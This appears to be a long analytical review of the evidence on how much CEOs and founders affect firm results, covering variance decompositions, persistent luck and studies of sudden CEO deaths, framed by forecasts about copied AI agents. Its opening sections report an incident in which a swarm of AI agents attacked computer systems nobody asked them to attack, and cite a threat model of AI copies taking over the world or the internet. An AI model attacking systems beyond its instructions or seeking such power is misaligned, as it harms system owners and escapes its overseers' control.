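# How much exceptional individuals explain outcomes, and what that implies for AI agents

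## The claim that copies of an exceptional agent would succeed

Some forecasters predict the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) by reasoning from exceptional people. A few founders, scientists and statesmen seem to have achieved far more than their peers. An AI agent pursues a goal by taking actions over hours or days, rather than only answering questions as a simple chatbot does, and its owners can run as many copies of it as their computers allow. The forecasters infer that if developers build an agent as able as one of those people, they will soon have thousands or millions of them, and that these copies would do things that ordinary people and organisations mostly fail to do. Economists, historians and management scholars have long studied how much individuals matter to firms, countries and sciences. Whether their findings apply to AI agents is a separate question, and the evidence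 on it is newer.

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the technology podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AIs. He writes that the human Elon Musk cannot become "100 Elons", each taking on a different industry with $100 million in seed money, but an AI Musk could put copies of himself to work everywhere from battery design to the dealership's repair shop. In his scenario, Google could likewise have a million equivalents of its star engineers, with their judgment and unwritten know-how intact, and a firm could copy whole teams, such as the early staff of SpaceX, for a thousand projects at once.

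Patel gives only a 25% chance that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. His claim is also weaker than the image of 100 Elons suggests. It is conditional on thinking Musk is especially gifted at creating hardware companies, and Patel never predicts that most of the hundred would succeed. Much of his case rests on selection, in which an AI firm can copy whatever has worked while profits and losses in the market eliminate the rest. A firm could lose ninety of a hundred ventures and still grow very rich on the other ten. The stronger claim that exceptional copies would reliably reach difficult goals needs a separate argument.

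In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay on the dangers of advanced AI, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, supposes that 50 million people appear somewhere in the world around 2027, all "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist". They represent millions of instances of one AI model, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, alone or together, on tasks that may take weeks. Amodei judges that this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to try. The 50 million is a hypothetical figure, but the headline of a report in Fortune magazine, *'Country of geniuses in a data center'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), presented it as a prediction about every AI cluster.

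By September 2026 Amodei was reasoning from real agents. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines. The incident is good evidence that many agents can work together towards a shared goal. The step from minimal damage to hundreds of billions of dollars depends on a judgment about how much more harm a more capable swarm could do.

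### The argument in four premises

Neither Patel nor Amodei sets the reasoning out step by step. In full it needs four premises:

1. Some people achieve much more than others because of their own ability and drive.
2. An AI agent with equal or greater ability would get correspondingly greater results.
3. That ability would work again on new attempts and in new settings.
4. Running many copies turns a fair chance of success into a reliable one.

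In this argument, a copy is one running instance of an AI model. All copies have the same weights, which are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it behaves.

Studies of people can test whether someone succeeded because of ability and drive, and whether they can do it again, but cannot show on their own that an equally able AI agent would get the same results. A person also brings other things to a task, such as a body, legal standing and acquaintances made over twenty years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes of "the enormous returns to intelligence in terms of power in the world", but he mentions this in passing, as a reason to fear a sudden seizure of power, and does not argue for it there. He has also said that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

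Patel's picture depends most on ability carrying over to new settings. He assumes a gift for hardware companies, yet sends each of the hundred copies into a different industry. Copies of one model also share its weaknesses. Amodei warns that the industry's common training and alignment techniques "may fail in a correlated way". He is discussing the hope that good AIs would hold bad ones in check, but the same worry applies to a hundred copies attempting one task.

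The conclusion could also be true even if the premise about exceptional people is false. AI agents might reach difficult goals through speed, low cost or pooled memory, which no founder has had to the same degree, and Patel himself insists that the collective advantages of AIs have nothing to do with raw IQ. Evidence that chief executives matter less than their admirers think would therefore weaken one argument that AI will have a large impact, but it would not show that the impact will be small.

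The premise about people is much older than AI. Thomas Carlyle, a Scottish historian, held in 1840 that world history is essentially the biographies of great men, whose greatness was inborn and who came forward when their people needed them. According to *Great Man theory* (Dziak, 2020), Carlyle ranked highest those who could fill several heroic roles, which is close to the premise that ability works in new settings. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer replied that societies produce their great men and give them the qualities that make them powerful. By the middle of the twentieth century, opinion had moved away from Carlyle, partly because behavioural scientists had evidence that leaders more often learn their skills than inherit them. Spencer's reply leaves open how much difference great individuals make, since a society may produce a founder who then does what nobody else in it would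 have done. But it matters for copying, because if a founder's success drew on particular colleagues and a market that happened to be ready, a copy of the founder's abilities put to work elsewhere lacks part of what produced the success.

### Agency, intelligence and position

Proponents want to copy agency as well as intelligence. Agency here means the capacity to set goals, persist in them and find ways round obstacles, while intelligence is the capacity to solve problems. A person can be very intelligent without starting anything. Psychologists study something very similar to agency under the name of personal initiative. *Initiative in Work Teams* divides it into pursuing self-set goals, anticipating problems and opportunities, overcoming barriers, being loyal to the organisation's aims and being able to modify one's surroundings.

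Several people in technology think that agency is scarcer than intelligence. Osmani (2025), in *High Agency Matters*, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy saying so and retells a thought experiment by the investor Paul Graham. It starts with someone who has full marks for both intelligence and determination. Reducing their determination soon produces a brilliant person who gets nothing done, while reducing their intelligence instead may still leave the owner of a profitable business. These are the impressions of people who have watched many careers, mostly successful ones. If they are right, a model that outscores every human on reasoning tests may still get less done than an exceptional founder.

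A trial in Togo provides better evidence that agency has an effect of its own. Campos, Frese and colleagues (2017), in *Teaching personal initiative beats traditional training in boosting small business*, randomly divided 1,500 small businesses in Lomé, the capital, into three groups of 500. They offered owners in one group a standard course in accounting, marketing and staff management. They offered another group a personal initiative course of the same length, which covered setting goals, spotting opportunities and overcoming setbacks. The third group got no training. Over the next two and a half years, the initiative course raised monthly profits by 30% relative to the untrained group. The standard course raised them by 11%, which was not statistically significant. Both courses led owners to adopt good business practices to almost the same extent, so better bookkeeping does not explain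 the gap. Owners who took the initiative course introduced more new products, and more of those products were their own idea.

The gains lasted, though unevenly. *Long-Term and Lasting Impacts of Personal Initiative Training on Entrepreneurial Success* (Campos, Frese and colleagues, 2025) found that profits were still $91 a month higher on average after seven years. *Thinking like an Entrepreneur*, a summary from the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, reports that men who had taken the course were earning $148 a month more, a rise of 77%. The estimated gain for women was about a quarter as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although men and women had gained about equally after two years. Men had since built up more equipment and other capital, and more confidence in running their businesses. So drive does cause better results, at least among ordinary owners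 whose businesses earned about $200 a month at the start, but the size of the gain depends on what else the owner has or can get.

Agency and intelligence are also harder to separate than the thought experiment implies. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes agency as seven capacities that an agent can have to different degrees: representing its surroundings, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning and acting without outside control. The paper argues that intelligence grows through agency, because an agent that acts finds out where its expectations were wrong. It also says that people still set most of the goals of today's AI agents, which choose only the sub-goals and the plan. An AI copy of Musk instructed to build a car company would therefore do only part of his job. Choosing cars when most investors would have chosen something else was arguably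 a large part of what made him exceptional.

Some of an exceptional person's power comes from their position. A chief executive can direct thousands of people with a memo, and a famous founder can raise money on his name, but someone else in the same position would have much of the same power. Patel gives each copy of Elon Musk $100 million, so he assumes away the difficulty most new founders have in raising money. He also concedes that even if General Motors could copy engineers as good as any of Tesla's, it would still lack Tesla's self-driving software and the driving data behind it. In Togo, the initiative course helped owners get more money in gifts but did not make them more likely to get a loan.

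*Agents without Agency*, by Greta Timaite and Michael Castelle of the University of Warwick, draws on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is a status people grant one another in particular situations. On this view, nobody could copy agency, and it makes no sense to say that a model has "more" of it. This goes too far as an objection to measuring initiative, since the Togo trial changed something in individual owners that later showed up in their accounts. It has more force as an objection to drawing conclusions about AI from evidence about people. A founder gets things done partly because banks, employees and courts treat him as someone who can make promises and answer for them. Copying a model's weights doesn't copy that treatment, so an AI agent would have to win it or work through people who already have it.

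### Hard goals and reliability

A hard goal is one that most competent attempts fail to reach, such as founding a company that comes to dominate an established industry. Staying in business in Lomé was not a hard goal. Campos and colleagues found that 93% of the untrained owners were still operating at the last survey, and neither course changed the survival rate. With so few closures to prevent, the trial could hardly have shown whether initiative helps where most attempts fail. Difficulty also depends on who is trying. A machine may easily reach a goal that nearly every competent person fails to reach, so difficulty has to be judged by how often competent people with the resources usual in the field succeed.

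An agent is reliable at a goal if it reaches that goal in nearly every attempt, or roughly nine times in ten. The reliability of a single copy may differ greatly from that of a group. An investor who backs a hundred copies may need only one to succeed, but a company run by a single copy needs that one to succeed. Some goals also allow only one real attempt. For example, a hundred copies cannot each be first into the same market or negotiate the same treaty.

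### Three questions about individuals

Disputes about exceptional people often run together three questions that have different answers:

- **What share of the differences in results do individuals account for?** Researchers answer this with a variance decomposition, a statistical method that divides differences in results among sources such as industry, year, firm and chief executive.
- **What changes when one person replaces another?** This is the replacement effect: the change in results when a particular person gives way to the successor actually available.
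- **How likely is a given agent to succeed?** This is the chance of reaching a stated goal, and it depends on where the goal lies as well as on the agent.

Behind all of them stands the individual effect, the part of an outcome that would have differed had another person held the same position.

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a firm's result is the sum of two independent parts, the leader's contribution and everything else (the economy, rivals, luck). Each part follows a bell curve around zero, and leaders' contributions have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 1 point. An exceptional leader, in the top 2 or 3%, contributes 2 points, and the goal is a result of at least 6 points. The share that individuals account for is the variance of their contributions (the standard deviation squared) divided by the total variance. In a turbulent industry,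 where everything else has a standard deviation of 3 points, that share is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%.

| | Turbulent industry | Steady industry |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of everything else | 3 points | 1 point |
| Share of variance due to individuals | 10% | 50% |
| Average loss when an average leader succeeds the exceptional one | 2 points | 2 points |
| Chance that an average leader reaches the goal | 2.3% | about one in a billion |
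| Chance that the exceptional leader reaches the goal | 9.1% | 0.003% |

In the turbulent industry, individuals account for only a tenth of the variance, yet the exceptional leader is four times as likely as an average one to reach the goal. He still fails ten times out of eleven. In the steady industry, individuals account for half the variance, but almost no one reaches the goal because there is too little luck to carry even a very good leader that far. A large individual share is therefore no evidence that exceptional people succeed reliably, and the choice of leader can still matter a good deal when the share is small.

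The forecasters could still be right. If results kept rising in step with ability, then by the same arithmetic an agent ten standard deviations above the average leader would reach the goal about nine times in ten, even in the turbulent industry. Nobody has observed a person that far above the average, so we can't tell from data on human leaders whether results would keep rising up to that level of ability.

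## How much of a firm's results the chief executive accounts for

The imaginary leaders in the example above accounted for 10% of the variance in a turbulent industry and 50% in a steady one. Management scholars have used company accounts to estimate the share for real chief executives since 1972, and their estimates range from almost nothing to nearly 40%. They largely agree about how the firms performed. Most of the disagreement is about luck, especially luck that lasts several years and happens to fall within one person's time in charge.

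### Dividing up a firm's profits

Researchers often measure results by return on assets, which is a firm's net income for the year divided by its total assets. To carry out a variance decomposition, they write that number as a sum:

return on assets = overall average + year + industry + firm + chief executive + remainder

Every term between the average and the remainder is a fixed effect, a constant for whatever stays the same about one year, industry, firm or person. The year constant includes the effect of a recession that affects every firm, and the firm constant includes the effect of a strong brand or a bad location. The executive's constant is the average gap between the firm's results under that person and the results the other constants predict. The remainder is whatever else changes from year to year during one person's tenure.

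Researchers calculate the shares by adding the constants in stages. They first fit the year constants alone and record the R-squared, the fraction of the total variance that the fitted values reproduce. They then add the industry constants and credit the increase in R-squared to industry. They repeat this step for the firm constants and finally for the executives' constants. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO effect is significant and much larger than chance*, applied this procedure to 1,399 large American firms and their 3,627 chief executives between 1993 and 2012. Years accounted for 2.5% of the variance, industries for 9.3%, firms for 25.8% and chief executives for 18.0%, and the remaining 44.4% was unexplained.

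The executives' share depends heavily on the order of entry, and it jumped to 52.8% when Quigley and Graffin entered executives first. Almost every executive in such data runs only one firm, so a set of executive constants can capture the same differences as a firm constant. If a firm is always profitable, for example, each of its executives gets a high number. Whichever constants go in first therefore account for everything lasting about the firm. Entering executives last is the cautious choice, because it attributes to them only differences between people who ran the same firm. But it also attributes to the firm anything an executive built that outlasted their tenure.

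For the same reason, the method can't separate person from firm where one chief executive was in charge throughout, and Quigley and Graffin dropped such firms. Their data therefore exclude any founder who never hands over control, although this is the kind of person Patel imagines copying.

A multilevel model avoids the choice of order. It treats years as nested within executives, executives within firms and firms within industries, and assumes that the contributions at each level follow a bell curve. It estimates the width of each curve rather than a separate constant for each person. In Quigley and Graffin's data, the estimated variance was 13.7 for executives, 13.3 for firms and 2.9 for industries, out of a total of 62.8. The executives' share is 13.7 / 62.8, or 21.8%. Over a short tenure, such as five years, even two equally good executives will have somewhat different average results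 because of year-to-year noise, and the model subtracts the estimated effect of this noise.

### Estimates from 1972 onwards

The sociologists Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor published the first study of this kind in 1972, following 167 firms in 13 industries from 1946 to 1965. Leaders accounted for 14.5% of the variance in return on sales (net income divided by revenue), according to *Toward more accurate contextualization of the CEO effect on firm performance* (Hambrick and Quigley, 2014). Few firms then used the title of chief executive, so Lieberson and O'Connor counted any new president or chairman as a change of leader, which almost certainly introduced errors. A replication with 193 firms found 8.7%, and most later American studies found between 10% and 20%.

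Lieberson and O'Connor also found that leaders mattered much more in soap and toiletries than in shipbuilding, and that they generally mattered more in industries that advertise heavily. Management scholars explain such gaps by discretion, the freedom a position gives its holder to act on their own judgement. Discretion also differs between countries, and later work found that chief executives accounted for a much larger share of results in American firms than in Japanese ones.

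It may have changed over time too. Quigley and Hambrick (2015), in *Has the “CEO effect” increased in recent decades?*, traced the chief executives of 1,015 American firms back to 1950, searching old newspapers to find out who was really in charge. The executives' share of the variance rose on every measure they tried:

| Measure of results | Method | 1950–69 | 1970–89 | 1990–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
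| Return on sales | Constants in stages | 4.1% | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| Return on sales | Multilevel | 8.6% | 20.3% | 26.4% |
| Return on assets | Constants in stages | 7.8% | 10.8% | 15.7% |
| Return on assets | Multilevel | 13.8% | 17.8% | 22.9% |
| Market value relative to book value | Constants in stages | 7.4% | 9.5% | 13.8% |
| Market value relative to book value | Multilevel | 14.4% | 19.3% | 22.4% |

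The share of variance attributed to the chief executive, averaged across the six analyses, rose from 10–12% to about 20%. Over the same period, industry's share of the variance in return on sales fell from 38.7% to 3.7% in the analysis that added the constants in stages. Quigley and Hambrick suggest that shareholders began to demand bolder strategies, that competition sped up, and that executives had more options, such as moving production abroad. Firms' results also became much more volatile, which left more room for both executives and luck to affect them.

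Hambrick and Quigley argue in their earlier paper that the standard method understates how much chief executives affect results. They imagine a firm that earns 4% on its assets for five years under one executive, 8% for ten years under a second and 4% for five years under a third. The second executive raised the return by four points, but the method measures her against the firm's 20-year average. Her own results pulled that average up to 6%, so the method gives her credit for only two points. If her successor had kept the return at 8%, the average would have been 7% and she would have received credit for only one point, even though her improvement had lasted. By this method, Louis Gerstner, whom many people credit with saving IBM, rates as a poor chief executive.

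Hambrick and Quigley's alternative, "CEO in context", drops the firm constants. Instead, it controls for what each executive inherited, measured by the firm's return on assets in the two years before they started and how highly investors then valued the firm relative to its industry. It also controls for how the rest of the industry did in the same year. Among 830 chief executives of 315 American firms, this method put the executives' share at 38.5%, compared with 16.3% when the constants were added in stages and 20.4% in a multilevel model. The share was highest in industries where executives have high discretion (42.4%) and lowest where they have low discretion (28.3%), which Hambrick and Quigley took as support for the method.

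The drawback is that dropping the firm constants is partly a return to entering the executives first. Two years of profits and one market ratio cannot capture everything lasting about a firm, and whatever they miss is attributed to the executive. A firm that has just had two unlucky years will also tend to recover under anybody, and the method will credit the new executive with the recovery. *The "CEO in context" technique revisited* (Keller, Glaum and colleagues, 2023) applied the technique to a much larger American sample and still found a high executive share, though the firm's share grew too. So the high executive share was not an accident of one small dataset, but a larger sample does not remove a bias in the method.

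In 2003, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar used another method to separate the person from the firm: they followed managers who changed firms. If a manager's constant is about the same at both firms, it probably belongs to the manager. Bertrand and Schoar looked at profits and at policies such as investment, cash holdings and research spending. Managers who favoured buying other companies tended to spend less on research and development. Hambrick and Quigley report that executives' constants for return on assets were also correlated from one firm to the next.

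This is the closest the variance studies come to testing whether ability carries over to new settings. However, executives who run two firms are rare and unrepresentative. Alison Mackey found that only about 5–7% of the chief executives in her sample had run two. They had made an unusually large and positive difference in their first firms, and the second firms hired them hoping they would do it again.

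### How much of the measured effect is luck

In 2014 the management professor Markus Fitza tested what the standard method would find if chief executives had no influence. His data covered the 1,500 largest American firms from 1993 to 2012 (Carrier Management, 2015). He kept every firm, executive and year in place but replaced each return on assets with a random number. The executives should then have accounted for none of the results, but their average share over 100 trials was 13.3%. With the real returns it was 17.7%. Fitza subtracted the top of the range he got from random numbers, 13.8%, and concluded that only 3.9% clearly exceeded chance, or up to 5.0% in other versions of the analysis.

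An invented example shows where the 13.3% comes from. Each of many firms has four executives over 20 years, who serve five years each, and every year's result is an independent random number with a variance of 1. An average of *n* such numbers has a variance of 1/*n*. The firms' 20-year averages therefore have a variance of 1/20, so the firm constants account for 5% of the total variance. The executives' five-year averages have a variance of 1/5, or 20% of the total. The firm constants already account for 5 of those 20 points, so the executives' constants account for the other 15, even though the executives had no effect on the results.

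In larger datasets, a set of constants will appear to explain a share of the variation in pure noise roughly equal to the number of constants added divided by the number of observations. Quigley and Graffin had 3,627 executives, 1,399 firms and 20,348 yearly observations, so the expected share is (3,627 − 1,399) / 20,348, or 10.9%. When they repeated Fitza's experiment, they got 11.0%. His figure was higher mainly because he included executives who served for a single year, whose constants fit their one result perfectly.

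Quigley and Graffin replied that a standard correction, adjusted R-squared, already deals with this. It rises only when extra constants explain more than the same number would by chance. By that measure, the executives' share was 13.0% in the real data and zero in the random data. With the multilevel model, the shares were 21.8% and 0.1%.

Quigley and Graffin are right that Fitza subtracted too much. He replaced all of the variance with noise, but in real data only part of it is noise, 54% by their estimate, and the executives' constants can absorb only that part. Noise of this kind would therefore account for about 6 of the 18 points attributed to executives, rather than 11 or more.

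But Quigley and Graffin conceded that they had not accounted for luck that lasts an executive's whole tenure. A new executive may launch a product that was almost ready when they arrived, or may inherit a disaster, as Mary Barra did with General Motors' recall of faulty ignition switches. They thought such luck would probably cancel out over many executives, since it hides real differences as often as it creates false ones. That would be true of an average, but they were measuring a variance. If luck is unrelated to ability, their variances add, so lasting luck makes executives seem to differ more than they do.

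Fitza (2017) replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the chief executives' effect is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method one uses. His original random numbers were independent from year to year, but luck in business often carries over, as when a lawsuit or a fashionable product affects profits for years.

The example with four executives shows how much this matters. Suppose now that half of each year's luck carries over into the next year, and that the executives still do nothing:

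| | Luck is new every year | Half of the luck carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Share absorbed by firm constants | 5% | 14% |
| Further share absorbed by executives' constants | 15% | 30.5% |
| Executives' share by adjusted R-squared | 0% | 21% |
| Executives' share in an ordinary multilevel model | 0% | 27% |

Both of Quigley and Graffin's corrections work only when each year's luck is independent of the previous year's. Their trials with random numbers could not have revealed this problem, because each number was independent of the one before. The carry-over of one half is invented, so the table doesn't prove that real executives have no effect. But executives who make no difference could still produce a measured share of around 20%, even after these corrections.

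The rise in the chief executive's estimated share since the 1950s is open to the same doubt. In Quigley and Hambrick's analysis that added the constants in stages, the unexplained part of the variance in return on sales grew from 12.3% to 44.7% over that period. The noisier the results, the more noise the executives' constants will absorb. The multilevel estimates allow for this if the noise is independent from year to year, but they would also rise if lasting luck had become more common.

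### Tests that allow for lasting luck

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, designed a test that works without knowing how long luck lasts. They run the usual regression with a constant for each leader and record the R-squared. Then they repeatedly shuffle the order in which each firm's leaders served, keeping each tenure the same length, and rerun the regression. If leaders make a difference, results will tend to change when one leader actually replaced another. The shuffled tenures won't line up with those changes, so they will fit the data less well. Lasting luck raises the R-squared of the real and shuffled data equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

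The ordinary figures can mislead badly. When Berry and Fowler randomly shuffled the terms of mayors in large American cities, constants for the shuffled mayors appeared to explain 61% of the variation in employment, almost exactly as much as those for the real mayors. Even by adjusted R-squared, the shuffled mayors appeared to explain 53%.

Berry and Fowler's data on chief executives covered nearly 600 large American firms from 1970 to the mid-2010s. Executives' constants explained 13.6% of the variation in return on assets in the real data, compared with an average of 14.7% in the shuffled data. Of the nine outcomes they looked at, including investment, debt and cash flow, only cash holdings passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, though spending on overheads came close. With nine independent outcomes, there would be a 37% chance of at least one passing by luck.

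To check whether their test would detect leaders' effects if they existed, Berry and Fowler added effects of known size to their datasets. The test usually missed effects that accounted for 5% of the variation, but in most settings it reliably detected those that accounted for 15%. It also found clear effects outside business. Coaches in American football, basketball, baseball and ice hockey accounted for roughly 20–30% of the variation in their teams' winning records, after allowing for the strength of the opposition. National leaders affected economic growth and state governors affected public finances and property crime, but mayors had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured.

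Luck is not a plausible explanation for Bill Belichick's record over his first 17 seasons coaching the New England Patriots. Berry and Fowler simulated 10,000 American football leagues in which coaches made no difference, and a coach matched that record in only five of them. So at least one famous leader probably was exceptional. But luck could account for any coach's first four seasons, however good. Adam Walsh had the best first season on record in 1945, and 62% of the simulated leagues produced one as good. His next season was mediocre, and he never coached professionally again. Many business careers that people cite as proof of exceptional ability include fewer independent results than 17 seasons of football.

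Chief executives may show no effect because they have little influence on profits, or because boards choose so carefully that the people who reach the top are about equally good. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, since it compares executives only with others who ran the same firm. If careful selection is the reason, replacing a chief executive with a random employee could still be ruinous. Boards also choose when to replace an executive, which could distort the results. Studies of sudden deaths avoid this problem. Berry and Fowler found little sign of it in their data, since the chance that a chief executive left in a given year depended only very weakly on recent profits.

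Researchers have also used random reassignment to check the studies of managers who switch firms. *A critical assessment of the two-way fixed-effects model* (Carow, 2024) describes how Jarosiewicz and Ross re-examined Bertrand and Schoar's findings in 2023 by assigning managers at random to firms where they had never worked. The managers' constants explained about as much as before, and sometimes more, which suggests that the original constants had been fitting noise. In 2013, Fee, Hadlock and Pierce had used similar checks that broke the link between managers and firms.

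Carow defends a more careful version of the method. His simulations show that when few managers move between firms, random reassignment can leave the explanatory power intact even if managers really differ. He therefore recommends running the same check on simulated results with a known manager effect, to see how large a drop to expect. This makes the criticism less decisive for any particular dataset, but it also means that a manager effect must be tested separately in each dataset before anyone relies on it.

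*Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens* tests whether knowing who is in charge helps a model predict firm results outside its training data, as it should if an executive's past results reflect lasting ability. The study covers 1,245 firms and 1,779 chief executives over 20 years. In close to 100 models, the executive's identity added little accuracy once the model had information about the firm. However, the data include only about 1.4 executives per firm, and where one person was in charge for most of the period, the firm's record already contains most of what the model could learn about that person.

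Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt (2023), in *The CEO effect and performance variation over time*, tried to account for lasting luck with a multilevel model in which one year's performance carries over into the next. They concluded that the much larger effects in recent studies that measure executives against a changing context are spurious. They also rejected the claim that the executives' effect is nearly indistinguishable from chance. Their model has to assume a particular pattern for how luck fades, which Berry and Fowler's shuffling does not. But shuffling can easily miss a small effect, so the two findings are compatible if the true share is small but above zero.

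### Real and fictitious successions in Hungary

Some of the best evidence that executives matter comes from *CEOs and Firm Performance* (2025), by Miklós Koren and colleagues, which uses official records of every Hungarian firm and chief executive from 1992 to 2022. Comparing executives who serve only a few years is risky, because a researcher who calls a successor "better" when results improve will always find that better successors improve results. To correct for this, the study invents successions at random in firms where the same person stayed in charge. A new executive can't have caused the changes in performance at these fictitious successions, so the study subtracts them from the changes at real ones. After this correction, performance rises 3% when a better executive takes over and falls 2% when a worse one does.

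These effects of replacing a chief executive look modest. Yet *CEOs and Firm Performance* also finds that changes of chief executive contribute 30% of the growth in productivity variance during a firm's first ten years. Both results can be true because the 30% covers only the growth in productivity differences after firms start. Firms can already differ greatly at the start, before any of them has changed its chief executive, and the 30% excludes those differences.

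Averages also obscure large changes, which contribute most to variance because it depends on squares. Suppose that one succession in ten moves productivity up or down by 20%, and the other nine move it by 1%. The average move is 2.9%, but the successions create about five times as much variance as they would if each moved productivity by exactly 2.9%. With one succession per firm, they would add about 0.004 to the variance. If new firms already differed with a standard deviation of 50%, a variance of 0.25, and the variance grew by 0.0136 over ten years, successions would account for 30% of the growth but less than 2% of the final variance. These numbers are invented, and firms that change executives more than once would accumulate larger effects, but a 3% gain and a 30% contribution to the growth in variance can describe the same firms.

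### The range that survives correction

For the yearly profitability of large American firms, the estimates that allow for lasting luck suggest an executive share between just above zero and about 15%. The lower half of that range is more likely, because Berry and Fowler found no effect and would probably have detected a share of 15%. The results from Rönkkö and colleagues suggest that the share is above zero. So do the Hungarian successions, though they come from a different economy and include much smaller firms. The estimate of 38.5% is too high, and the usual 10–20% probably is too.

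Even a small share of the variance can be worth a lot of money. In Quigley and Graffin's sample, the average return on assets was 4.6%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points. If executives account for 5% of the variance, their contributions have a standard deviation of √0.05 × 7.6, or 1.7 points. An executive one standard deviation better than average would then raise an average firm's return from 4.6% to 6.3%. If the share is 15%, the same executive would raise it to 7.5%.

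## What happens to a firm when its leader suddenly dies or falls ill

Boards often replace a chief executive after two or three bad years, and they may change the firm's strategy and lenders at the same time. It is then hard to tell which change affected the firm's results. The timing of a leader's death in a plane crash or from an unexpected heart attack has little to do with how the firm is doing. Economists therefore treat such a death as a natural experiment, an event outside anyone's control that changes who is in charge, and compare the firm with similar firms whose leaders lived.

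### What a death and a hospital stay measure

A death shows the replacement effect, which depends on three things:

replacement effect = successor's contribution − former leader's contribution − cost of the transition

The effect of losing a leader depends as much on the successor as on the leader. As in Berry and Fowler's comparisons, a small effect may therefore mean only that the two were about equally good.

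Studies of deaths also miss whatever part of a leader's contribution remains after the leader dies. Becker and Hvide (2015), in *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?*, imagine a small restaurant whose founder chooses the street corner, the menu and the first staff. Someone else might then run it just as well, so the founder's death would do little harm, even though the restaurant would not exist without the founder.

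Unlike a chief executive who dies, one who is hospitalized can keep the post. With no successor or handover, researchers can compare the same firm when the same leader is well and when they are in hospital. The difference shows how much the leader's absence hurts the firm. The absence of a merely competent leader would hurt it too, if nobody else could do the work in the meantime.

### Share prices after a sudden death

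For publicly traded firms, researchers can use an event study. They take the change in a firm's share price in the days around an event and subtract the change in the whole market over the same days. The difference, called the abnormal return, estimates how much the news changed investors' valuation of the firm.

For *Good and Bad CEOs* (2023, revised May 2026), Jenter, Matveyev and Roth searched news reports and company filings for chief executives of listed American firms who died in office between 1980 and 2012. They found 449, of whom 152 died suddenly, with no earlier sign of ill health. They left out ten suicides, since a failing business might have contributed, and checked that the firms had not been doing badly in the two years before a sudden death. The full sample includes Apple and McDonald's, but half of the firms had assets of less than $92 million.

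The average share-price reaction to a leader's sudden death was small. Prices fell by 1.7% on the day of the announcement and by 1.0% over the four days around it, though the four-day fall was not statistically significant. Earlier event studies, most covering fewer than a hundred deaths, also found averages close to zero. But in a tenth of cases the price fell by at least 13% over the four days, and in another tenth it rose by at least 11%.

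If boards choose successors from the same pool as their predecessors, the average share-price reaction to a leader's death should be near zero, because some firms get a worse leader and others get a better one. If one firm loses 10% of its value and another gains 10%, the average change is zero, even though each death mattered a great deal. Researchers therefore also need to compare the spread of the reactions with the spread of share-price changes in ordinary weeks.

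In an ordinary four-day period, a tenth of these firms' share prices fell by 6.1% or more and a tenth rose by 6.4% or more. If the changes roughly follow a bell curve, their standard deviation was about 4.9% in ordinary periods and 9.4% around a death. The variances of independent influences add, so the standard deviation of the price changes caused by the deaths themselves was √(9.4² − 4.9²), or about 8%. If investors expected an average successor every time, 8% is also the standard deviation of leaders' value to shareholders. If investors already knew the successor, and successors vary as much as the people they replace, the 8% combines differences among leaders with differences among successors, and the standard deviation for each group is 8 / √2, or 5.7%.

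By this rough estimate, a chief executive two standard deviations above the average adds between 11% and 16% to a firm's market value, including any difference in pay and the cost of a handover. That is a large gain for the owners, but much smaller than the gap between an ordinary firm and one that dominates its industry. But the estimate covers only the years the leader had left, and the average chief executive in the sample died at 62.

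The reactions differed greatly between kinds of leader and kinds of firm:

| Sudden death in | Average abnormal return over four days |
|---|---|
| Firms with a chief executive under 59 | −3.4% |
| Firms with a chief executive over 65 | +4.4% |
| Firms led by a young founder | −5.9% |
| Firms led by an old founder | +7.0% |
| The smallest third of firms | −6.7% |
| The largest third of firms | +1.6% (not significant) |
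| Firms listed within the past six years | −4.0% |
| Firms listed for longer | +0.7% |

The share price gains after the deaths of older leaders are hard to reconcile with a well-run market for executives. If every board already had the best person it could get for the money, no death could make a firm more valuable. Jenter and colleagues suggest that many older leaders had become too powerful for their boards to remove. Consistent with this, share prices rose after the deaths of older chief executives who had been in charge for a long time, but not after the deaths of those who had been there for only a few years. A long tenure is therefore poor evidence of exceptional ability. Across founders of all ages, the average share price reaction to a death was the same as for other chief executives.

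Age, firm size and the other recorded characteristics explain less than 35% of the variation in the reactions, so investors seem to have judged leaders mostly on other information. Those judgments could have been wrong, so Jenter and colleagues followed the firms for up to three years and compared them with others of similar size in the same industries.

Two years after a sudden death, average profitability had hardly changed, much as Fee, Hadlock and Pierce had found in a smaller sample. But individual firms' returns on assets had moved up or down by 1.3 percentage points more than usual, in firms where the typical return was 6%. Profits tended to fall in the firms whose share prices had fallen most and to rise in those whose share prices had risen most.

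The first reaction also predicted which firms would survive. Within three years, the third of firms with the worst reactions had gone bankrupt or otherwise failed 8.5 percentage points more often than comparable firms, while the third with the best reactions had failed 5.7 points less often. A 14.2-point gap between the two groups would appear about 6% of the time even if the reactions predicted nothing. Each third contained only about 50 firms, so 8.5 points is about four extra failures. The results for profits point the same way and are firmer.

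The deaths of the other 297 leaders are harder to interpret because they followed an illness. In the 80 cases where Jenter and colleagues could date the first news of the illness, share prices rose by 2% on average when the leader's departure was announced, apparently because investors had been waiting for the sick chief executive to leave. Studies that combine such cases with sudden deaths mix the damage done by a long illness with the effect of changing leaders.

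### Leaders in hospital

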